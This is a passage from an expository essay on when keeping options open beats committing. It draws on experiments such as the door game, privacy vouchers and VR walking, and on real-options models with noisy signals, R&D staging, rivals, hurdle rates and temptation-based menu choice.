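The article's main text does not give the number of points that the simpler strategies lose. In the three-chest game, choosing by the labels scored only about 1 percent below the best possible score when half of the chests changed. If the loss in the larger game is similar, the volunteers had little reason to do anything more complicated. But they made seven choices instead of two, so the figure may not apply to the larger game. Lei and colleagues say that simple rules suited their task, and that they are not suggesting that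 people always ignore expected value.

### Paying to keep doors open

*Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) also tests whether people value flexibility, by charging them for it in a computer game. Three doors lead to three rooms, and a player has 100 clicks. Each click inside a room pays a few cents, and moving to another room uses up a click. In one version, all the doors stay available. In the other, a door shrinks whenever the player clicks elsewhere and disappears for good after 15 such clicks, but a visit restores it to full size.

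The 157 players in the first experiment switched rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors stayed available and 16.7 times when the doors could disappear. Every room paid an average of 3 cents per click, so the extra switching cost about 28 cents, out of at most about $3. But the players didn't know that the rooms paid the same, and some switching was a reasonable way to find out.

Shin and Ariely therefore gave some players in a second experiment a practice game and told others that all three rooms had the same average. These players switched less overall, but the threat of losing a door had about the same effect on them. Players whose doors could disappear were also more likely to visit a room for a single click and go straight back. Such a visit uses three clicks, and the player learns very little from it.

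In a third experiment, some players paid 3 cents for each switch. They switched 6.7 times on average and the others 10.8 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both groups, players switched 13.3 times when doors could disappear and 5.4 times when they could not, and the fee did not clearly change this gap. Shin and Ariely describe the fee as doubling the cost of switching, but their list of payoffs gives an average of 10 cents per click in this experiment. At that rate, the fee raised the cost by only 30 percent, so the test was weaker than they suggest.

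The last experiment, with 91 people, tested whether players wanted flexibility or simply disliked seeing a door disappear. Some players could bring back a lost door with just the usual click. They had the same future options as players whose doors never disappeared, so someone who cared only about flexibility would have behaved the same in both versions. But players who could bring doors back switched 10.4 times, compared with 6.1 when doors never disappeared and 12.8 when doors disappeared for good. About two-thirds of the extra switching therefore remained when the loss had no practical effect. Shin and Ariely conclude that aversion to loss matters more than a desire for flexibility. With only about 18 people per group, the study can't rule out that flexibility explains the other third.

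Two later studies found the same effect and showed when it is weaker. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When the rooms behind the doors all had the same average payoff, players whose doors could disappear kept four to six of them open until the end. When some rooms paid five times as much as others, they kept only one to three open. People were more willing to let a door go when they could tell it paid poorly.

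In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) varied what players expected from slot machines. Their 63 students visited three imaginary casinos, each with three rooms. Rumour had it that the machines in one casino paid less the longer a player stayed, those in another paid more, and those in the third paid the same. In fact, payoffs did not depend on how long anyone stayed. In the casino rumoured to be stable, the threat of losing a room raised switching from 5.5 to 8.9 times per 100 clicks. The threat had a larger effect where players expected their current machine to get worse.

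So people keep more options open when they expect to need them. But a machine that steadily pays less is not volatile in the sense used here, because a player could plan for the decline using averages alone. In all these door games, each room's average payoff stayed fixed, though a player might learn more about it. The games show that people overpay to keep options that are unlikely to be useful, but not how much they would pay if the values were changing.

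### Paying to decide now

People were much less eager to keep their options open in an experiment on privacy. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) offered 357 Americans a choice between two Starbucks vouchers. One was worth $7, but a website would publish the name and favourite drink of anyone who chose it. The other was worth $5 and kept both private. People could choose at once or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. The vouchers arrived on the same date either way.

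| Price of each choice | Number of people | Chose at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both free | 119 | 93 (78%) | 26 (22%) |
| Waiting costs $1 | 118 | 101 (86%) | 17 (14%) |
| Choosing at once costs $1 | 120 | 47 (39%) | 73 (61%) |

Cofone concludes from two comparisons that people valued flexibility more than commitment. Seventeen people paid $1 to wait, while 12 paid $1 to choose the private voucher at once, perhaps to protect themselves from later temptation. Charging for an early choice also changed behaviour much more than charging for a late one.

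However, another 35 people paid $1 to choose the voucher that published their details. In total, 47 of 120 people paid $1 to decide immediately, while 17 of 118 paid $1 to decide later. Many others waited when they gained a dollar by waiting, but that does not show they would have paid to wait. Even when waiting was free, nearly four in five decided immediately.

These choices may not be mistakes. By the earlier formula, being able to choose later between two equally good outcomes is worth about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the difference between them. Someone who valued the two vouchers equally would gain $1 by waiting only if the email was likely to change the value they placed on privacy by around $2.50. Anyone with a clear preference would gain less. People learned little more from the email than that the website would list names and favourite drinks, so waiting for it was probably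 worth less than $1 to most of them.

Deciding later is also a nuisance, as Cofone acknowledges, because it means reading another email and thinking about the vouchers again. *Anticipated replanning costs influence resource-rational adaptation of planning depth in probabilistic environments* (2025) reports that how far ahead people plan depends partly on how burdensome they expect replanning to be. A flexible option may thus be worth less to a person than a calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that later choices take no effort. People who plan roughly to save effort could prefer to settle a matter at once for the same reason.

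### Waiting for the guard

Many people wait when waiting takes almost no effort. In *Predictive use of environmental regularities requires action relevance* (Kretzmeyer, Rothkopf and Fiehler, 2026), people wearing virtual reality headsets walked across a museum room to an exit on the left or the right. After about a metre, a guard appeared and blocked one of the two routes. In some sets of 20 trials, the guard was equally likely to block either side. In others, the guard blocked the same side 88 percent of the time, which the walkers had to discover for themselves.

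Of the 29 people in the first experiment, 18 mostly walked straight ahead until they saw the guard. Six moved slightly towards the side that was more likely to be open, and four drifted to one side or the other without a clear pattern. Only one consistently made a large early move towards the side more likely to be open. The researchers chose the number of groups and the weights on the measures that defined them, so the exact counts are somewhat arbitrary.

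Moving early to the wrong side added 0.68 metres to the walk, while moving early to the correct side saved only 0.09 metres. Even for someone who knew the 88 percent figure, the average gain from moving early was

$$0.88\times0.09-0.12\times0.68\approx-0.002\ \text{metres}.$$

Moving early and waiting were therefore equally good, to within a few millimetres. When both sides were equally likely, moving early added about 30 centimetres on average. A walker who never worked out the odds and always waited would have done as well as one who knew them perfectly. (These distances come from the walkers' own choices, not from trials in which the researchers told them when to turn, so they are only approximate.)

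Kretzmeyer and colleagues suggest that waiting also took less mental effort, since the walkers did not have to predict anything. They ran a second experiment with 25 new volunteers to check whether people could learn the odds if they had to. A longer barrier forced the walkers to choose a side before the guard appeared, and anyone who chose the blocked side had to walk back. By the last five trials of each biased block, 23 of the 25 were choosing the open side more often than chance. In late trials, the group was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for an ideal learner given the same sequence. The walkers in the first experiment could probably have learned the odds too, but had little reason to use them.

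### Why people keep some options and give up others

These experiments don't show that people generally prefer flexibility or commitment. The easiest course differed between the museum, where people could keep both routes open by walking straight ahead, and the voucher task, which they could finish by choosing at once. The door game is the exception, because players worked to keep options that were worth little. The screen showed each door shrinking, and one click was enough to save it.

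An investor who could wait but invests now also loses an option, the right to invest later, but nothing shrinks on a screen to show the loss. The investor gets a factory or a well in return, and may worry more about missing the opportunity than about losing the right to delay. Aversion to loss could therefore lead the same person both to give up too much to keep an option open and to invest too early. This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it.

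A simpler explanation is that people make a rough allowance for flexibility and don't adjust it enough to the circumstances. They would then give up too much for flexibility when little is likely to change, as in the door game, and too little when values are very volatile. McDonald's fixed hurdle rates lead to similar errors. But the students in the casinos adjusted their behaviour to what they expected, so any such allowance is not completely fixed.

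The contrast with real investment may also be smaller than it looks. The Texan oil firms seem to have responded to volatility roughly as the theory recommends, and the Oklahoma gas firms drilled, on average, only a little before the best trigger. Firms have much more at stake than volunteers playing for cents, and they can learn from their own results and those of their neighbours. Managers who invest too early may be responding to how their company pays them, in which case their timing would be weak evidence of whether they understand the value of waiting.

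## When does greater uncertainty favour commitment?

In the calculations so far, more volatility has either raised the value of a flexible option or left it unchanged. But those calculations assume that the chooser sees the new values correctly, can learn them without committing, and faces nobody who reacts to the choice. A firm with poor market research, or with a rival about to build, may do better to commit.

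### Choosing later on bad information

Suppose a new product has an 80 percent chance of earning $30 million and a 20 percent chance of losing $20 million. A firm that commits to launching it expects to make $20 million. A firm that keeps the right to cancel first sees the results of a market test. If the test is always right, this firm cancels only if the product would lose money, and it expects to make $24 million.

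Suppose the test is right only 70 percent of the time, but the firm always follows it. The firm launches a good product 56 percent of the time and a bad one 6 percent of the time, and earns $15.6 million on average. Committing would have earned it $4.4 million more, because it now abandons too many good products.

The firm's mistake is to trust the test too much. After a bad result, the product still has a 63 percent chance of being good, and launching it is worth $11.6 million on average. A firm that gave the test the right weight would launch the product whatever the result and expect $20 million, the same as by committing. Such a firm can lose nothing by having the choice except what it paid for the right to cancel, because it can always ignore the test.

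For a firm that always follows the test, flexibility beats commitment only if the test is right more than about 86 percent of the time. If the product would instead earn $35 million or lose $40 million, with the same probabilities and so the same average, that threshold falls to 78 percent. So even for this firm, a wider spread of outcomes favours flexibility, while a less reliable test favours commitment.

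Posen, Leiblein and Chen (2018), in *Toward a behavioral theory of real options*, distinguish *prospective* uncertainty, about what an asset will be worth in future, from *contemporaneous* uncertainty, about what it is worth now. Someone with an option on a share can look up the share's price, but a firm with a half-developed drug has to estimate the drug's value from trial data. Posen and colleagues conclude that greater uncertainty can lower the value of an option and make commitment more effective than flexibility. They warn of large losses for firms that overlook contemporaneous uncertainty and learn from results in a biased way.

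An earlier version, Posen, Leiblein and Chen (2014), in *Real Real Options*, sets out a model. A firm pays for the right to invest a fixed amount $K$ later. When the time comes, the logarithm of the project's true value is $s_1$, but the firm observes only

$$\hat{s}_1=s_1+n,$$

where $n$ is random noise that averages zero. The firm then combines this signal with its original belief $b_0$ to form a new one,

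$$b_1=(1-\alpha)\,b_0+\alpha\,\hat{s}_1,$$

and invests if $b_1$ is greater than the logarithm of $K$. The number $\alpha$ is the weight the firm gives to the signal. If there is no noise, the right weight is 1, and the model gives the same values as the standard Black–Scholes formula for financial options. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\lambda$ times the volatility, the best weight works out at $1/(1+\lambda^2)$.

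The table applies these equations to a project with an average value of $100 million, a cost of $128 million and volatility of 50 percent. It shows the average value of the right to invest, in millions of dollars, before subtracting its price.

| Noise compared with volatility | Firm gives the signal the right weight | Firm gives it half the right weight | Firm takes it at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
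| None | 11.0 | 9.1 | 11.0 |
| Half as large | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| Equal | 5.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Twice as large | 1.7 | 0.5 | −1.8 |

Posen and colleagues simulated firms that gave signals the right weight or too little. Both noise and slow learning reduced the value of the option to invest, mostly because firms turned down good projects. But the option still has some value to a firm that gives signals too little weight, because the firm invests only when the evidence is stronger than it needs to be. A firm that treats very noisy signals as accurate invests in many projects that only look good, and it would be better off without the option.

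For a firm that gives the signal the right weight, noise has the same effect on the value of the right to invest as reducing volatility from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$. This agrees with the earlier result that flexibility gains value only from changes the chooser will see before the last choice. The economist Rasmusen similarly distinguishes risk about a policy's expected profit, which benefits a firm that can abandon the policy, from noise in its cash flow, which harms the firm by making it harder to learn when to abandon the policy. Neither effect depends on risk aversion.

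Xerox's PARC laboratory invented much of modern personal computing, but Xerox failed to use the option it had paid for to sell these inventions. Posen and colleagues (2014) attribute this partly to the difficulty of judging the prospects of something like the computer mouse. The opposite mistake is also common. Guler (2007), whom they cite, found that venture capital firms wait too long before giving up on failing companies. A firm that never gives up on a project gets the same result as one that committed to it, less whatever it paid for the right to stop.

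None of this refutes the theory of flexibility, because the value of a later choice depends on how well the chooser will make it. *Deepening the real options debate*, a recent defence of option theory in management, also argues that the theory can accommodate learning and bias. But a firm that knows it overreacts to early results has a good reason to commit, though it could instead keep the right to cancel and require stronger evidence before using it.

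### Learning only by starting

The landowner in the earlier example could learn the site's value by waiting. In many research projects, the only way to learn is to start work, so uncertainty can be a reason to start.

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin illustrate this in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* with a two-stage project. Suppose the first stage costs $1 million and the second $10 million, and the finished project is expected to be worth $9 million. A firm that had to commit to both stages would refuse, because it would lose $2 million on average. But suppose the first stage will raise the expected value to $15 million or lower it to $3 million, with equal probability. If the firm can abandon the project when the value falls, it has an even chance of making $5 million on the second stage. Starting the project then earns $1.5 million on average, after subtracting the cost of the first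 stage.

If the first stage could move the expected value by only $2 million either way, starting would lose $500,000 on average. Bernanke's bad news principle is reversed here, because the firm will stop after bad news however bad it is. The case for starting therefore depends on the size and probability of the good news.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, derive a rule for projects with many small stages. Let $C$ be the expected cost of finishing the project, $\mu$ the expected benefit once it is finished, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that benefit. If $Y$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the firm should continue as long as

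$$C\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid Y\ge\mu\,].$$

The right-hand side is the average of the values of $Y$ that are at least $\mu$. It rises with both $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so greater uncertainty lowers the expected benefit needed to continue. If finishing the project will cost $10 million, the benefit must be at least $10 million when there is no uncertainty. An expected benefit of $7.9 million is enough when the standard deviation is $5 million, and $3.0 million is enough when it is $10 million. When it is $20 million, the firm should continue even if finishing the project regardless of results would lose it an expected $10.4 million on top of its costs. The firm will stop long before finishing unless the results improve.

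The rule assumes that the firm receives nothing until the project is complete, that it can stop at any moment, and that the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman also consider research that is useful but not necessary, such as a seismic test before building an oil rig. In that case greater uncertainty favours more testing before the firm either builds or gives up. If a planner must choose between a coal and a nuclear power station that look equally good, more research is always optimal in the model, whatever it costs.

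Weitzman and colleagues used the rule to assess whether the US government should subsidise making liquid fuel from coal, an idea much discussed after the 1973 oil embargo. Estimates of the cost ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. In their main case, a $10 billion programme would reduce the standard deviation of the estimated cost by $10 a barrel and could lead to an industry producing a million barrels a day. If the government had to commit to the whole programme at once, then on the same figures the fuel would have to be about $2.54 a barrel cheaper than imported oil to justify the programme. If the government could stop at any time, it should start even when it expected the fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil.

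In these cases, starting is the flexible option because the first stage leaves a later choice open, even though the money spent on it cannot be recovered. Refusing to start, and so never learning anything, is closer to a commitment. Greater uncertainty therefore still favours flexibility, as the theory predicts, provided that the sponsor will stop after bad news. A government that would not close a failing programme should use the stricter all-or-nothing test.

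### A rival who may move first

Rivals create a stronger reason to commit. *Real options theory in strategic management* describes a trade-off between investing in stages to stay flexible and moving first to pre-empt rivals.

Suppose a new market has room for one factory and there is only one suitable site. The site and factory together cost $50 million, whether the firm builds this year or next. The market is worth $60 million on average, and the firm will learn its true worth next year. The firm can build now, wait, or pay the owner $20 million to reserve the site for a year. The table shows the average profit from each plan in millions of dollars, ignoring interest.

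| What the market may be worth | Build now | Reserve the site | Wait, with no rival | Wait, and a rival takes the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for certain | 10 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 or 20 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 120 or 0 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 0 |

Without a rival, the firm should wait whenever the market is uncertain. If a rival will take the site, waiting is worth nothing and the firm must act now. In the middle row, it should commit to building, even though waiting would be worth $15 million more without a rival. In the last row, it should reserve the site, which keeps the rival out and still lets the firm avoid building in a worthless market. The rival therefore gives the firm a reason to act early, but greater volatility still favours reserving the site over committing to build.

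Often there is no single site to occupy, and a firm can keep rivals out only by convincing them that it will stay. Owning a factory that nobody else would buy helps convince them, because the firm will keep running it as long as the price of its output covers the running costs. A newcomer must therefore expect to compete with it. If the firm could sell the factory for what it cost, a rival might enter hoping the firm would leave. Irreversibility, a drawback in the earlier examples, makes the commitment believable here.

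The proof that a free choice cannot hurt assumes that nobody else behaves differently because the choice is open. If other people do, keeping the choice open can hurt. An analyst can still compare the options by expected value, but has to include other people's responses to each one.

Volatility can also weaken the case for strategic commitment. A government that binds itself to a policy may gain because other people rely on its promise, but it gives up the right to respond to events. *Commitment as investment under uncertainty* applies the mathematics of irreversible investment to this trade-off and finds that the value of waiting makes discretion more attractive, increasingly so as uncertainty grows.

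### A hurdle rate as a bargaining position

The earlier discussion treated hurdle rates as a substitute for calculating the value of waiting. Barry, Carlin and colleagues, in *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining*, give another reason to set them high. Managers often have to negotiate a project's cost with suppliers and landowners, and a manager who can't approve anything below a set return has a good reason to refuse a high price. Barry calls the hurdle rate "a line in the sand" in a Rice Business article about the research, *How Do Firms Actually Use Hurdle Rates?*

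For example, suppose a factory will bring in $110 million next year. At a cost of capital of 10 percent, that is worth $100 million today. Construction costs $60 million, and the land is worth $20 million to its present owner. The firm and the landowner can therefore gain a total of $20 million from a deal. If they share it equally, the firm pays $30 million for the land and gains $10 million.

If the firm has a hurdle rate of 20 percent, its manager can spend at most $91.7 million in total, which leaves $31.7 million for the land. If the two sides settle halfway between the owner's minimum and the manager's maximum, the price is about $25.8 million and the firm gains $14.2 million. The hurdle rate lowers the price by $4.2 million, and the deal still goes ahead.

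The hurdle would also stop some other deals. If the land were worth $35 million to its owner, the hurdle would prevent the firm from buying it for $37.5 million and gaining $2.5 million. A firm that met both kinds of owner equally often would still gain more with the hurdle, averaging $7.1 million instead of $6.25 million. Barry and colleagues show in their model that the bargaining advantage can exceed the loss from abandoned projects, even if the firm set its high hurdle for some other reason.

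Nearly 80 percent of finance chiefs in the surveys reported using a hurdle rate above the cost of capital. As the model predicts, firms were more likely to do so if they started from a weak bargaining position or had a low cost of capital. Realised returns tended to beat the hurdle rate. These patterns fit the bargaining explanation but do not show how much of the gap is due to bargaining, since a firm may also set a high hurdle rate because it values waiting or has too few managers.

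This argument depends little on uncertainty, since a hurdle rate could lower the price of land even if everyone knew exactly what the factory would earn. The benefit comes from limiting what the manager may accept, so an analysis of flexibility should count it as a separate advantage of committing.

### Effects inside the firm

Commitment can also change how a firm's staff behave. Chen and Jiang (2004), in *Positive hurdle rates without asymmetric information*, model a manager who shares in the profits from investment. If the firm commits to a positive hurdle rate, the manager has more reason to investigate projects before proposing them. The firm will sometimes reject a profitable project as a result, but it gets better information about all its projects.

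A right to cancel may have the opposite effect if people are reluctant to put scarce resources into something that could soon end. *Which Types of Investments Benefit from Retaining the Flexibility to Terminate?* tests this idea on American television, where networks commission some programmes as a full series and try out others with a pilot episode first. It hypothesises that the right to cancel may not improve results when the early stages teach little and the project depends on certain kinds of internal resources. For example, a comedy that takes half a season to attract an audience might gain little from a pilot and suffer badly if its best writers took safer jobs.

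If the right to cancel is valuable but lowers the chance of success, the two effects can offset each other. Suppose a series has a 60 percent chance of earning $10 million and otherwise loses $5 million. Committing to it is worth $4 million. A perfectly informative pilot would raise this to $6 million if nothing else changed. But if uncertainty about cancellation lowered the chance of success to 35 percent, the flexible plan would be worth only $3.5 million.

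### What it costs to keep a choice open

Flexibility can also have running costs, including income lost by waiting, the cost of changing course, and upkeep, such as the tax on an empty plot or the wages of a team waiting to start building. In Chávez and Shachter's party example, the cost of changing course could make the porch a poor choice.

Upkeep matters most when the timing of the news is unknown. If keeping an option open costs $m$ a year and the news has a constant chance $h$ of arriving each year, the average total cost is $m/h$. Suppose flexibility is worth $1.6 million once the news arrives, upkeep is $200,000 a year and the committed option has no other advantage. Ignoring interest, keeping the choice open pays only if the chance of news is more than 12.5 percent a year. Greater volatility raises the value of flexibility above $1.6 million, but uncertainty that will not be resolved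 for decades only adds to the upkeep.

Gervais, Heaton and Odean (2002) argue in *The Positive Role of Overconfidence and Optimism in Investment Policy* that risk-averse managers put off investment longer than is good for shareholders. Overconfident managers underestimate the risk and so invest sooner, which can make the firm more valuable. A firm with cautious managers might get some of the same benefit by setting a deadline for the decision.

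### Larger and smaller menus

Temptation is a different kind of disadvantage, because an option can harm a person who never takes it. Economists study this by asking people to choose between *menus*, the sets of options they will choose from later. For someone who knows their own tastes and has perfect self-control, a menu is worth as much as its best option.

David Kreps (1979) considered people who do not yet know what they will want. A diner who might want either fish or steak tomorrow would rather book a restaurant that serves both than one that serves only fish or only steak. In a simple version of the model, if taste $i$ has probability $p_i$ and gives option $x$ the value $u_i(x)$, menu $A$ is worth

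$$\sum_i p_i\max_{x\in A}u_i(x).$$

Adding something to the menu can never lower this sum, so a larger menu is at least as good. This is the usual argument for flexibility, except that the uncertainty is about the diner's tastes instead of the outside world.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) explained why someone might prefer a smaller menu. In their model, each option has a long-term value $u$ and a temptation value $v$, and menu $A$ is worth

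$$\max_{x\in A}\,[u(x)+v(x)]-\max_{y\in A}v(y).$$

The person chooses the option with the highest total of the two values. Resisting the most tempting option takes effort, which lowers the person's utility by the difference between that option's temptation value and the chosen option's.

Suppose that for a dieter, fish has a long-term value of 10 and a temptation value of 1, and a burger has values of 4 and 3. A menu with only fish is worth 10. With both on the menu, the dieter still eats fish but uses 2 units of effort to resist the burger, so the menu is worth 8. If the burger's temptation value were 8, the dieter would eat it, and the menu would be worth only 4.

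Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for people who would restrict their options even though they expected to resist temptation. Volunteers did a tedious task during which they might be able to read a story. They first ranked menus with and without the story, and a random draw then decided which menu they got, so Toussaert could observe people who had wanted to remove the story but had to face it anyway. Between a quarter and a third of the volunteers fitted Gul and Pesendorfer's description.

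Other people restrict their options because they expect to give in to temptation. In a common model, a person's aims change as the temptation gets closer, so they no longer want to carry out their earlier plan. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) contrasts this with its own model, in which aims stay consistent but resisting temptation lowers a person's utility. The proof that a free choice cannot hurt fails in both models because it assumes that aims do not change and that an option has no effect unless someone takes it.

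Uncertainty about one's own tastes still favours the larger menu. If the dieter turns out not to want fish at all, so that it has no value and no appeal, the fish-only menu is worth nothing, while the menu with both is worth 4. With the weaker temptation, the larger menu is better once the chance of this exceeds one in three.

*Commitment Vs. Flexibility* combines the two approaches in a model of saving. People in the model expect both to learn more about their needs and to feel tempted to spend, and the paper works out which choices they should leave themselves. They could choose something between total freedom and a fixed plan, such as locking away part of their savings and keeping the rest for emergencies.
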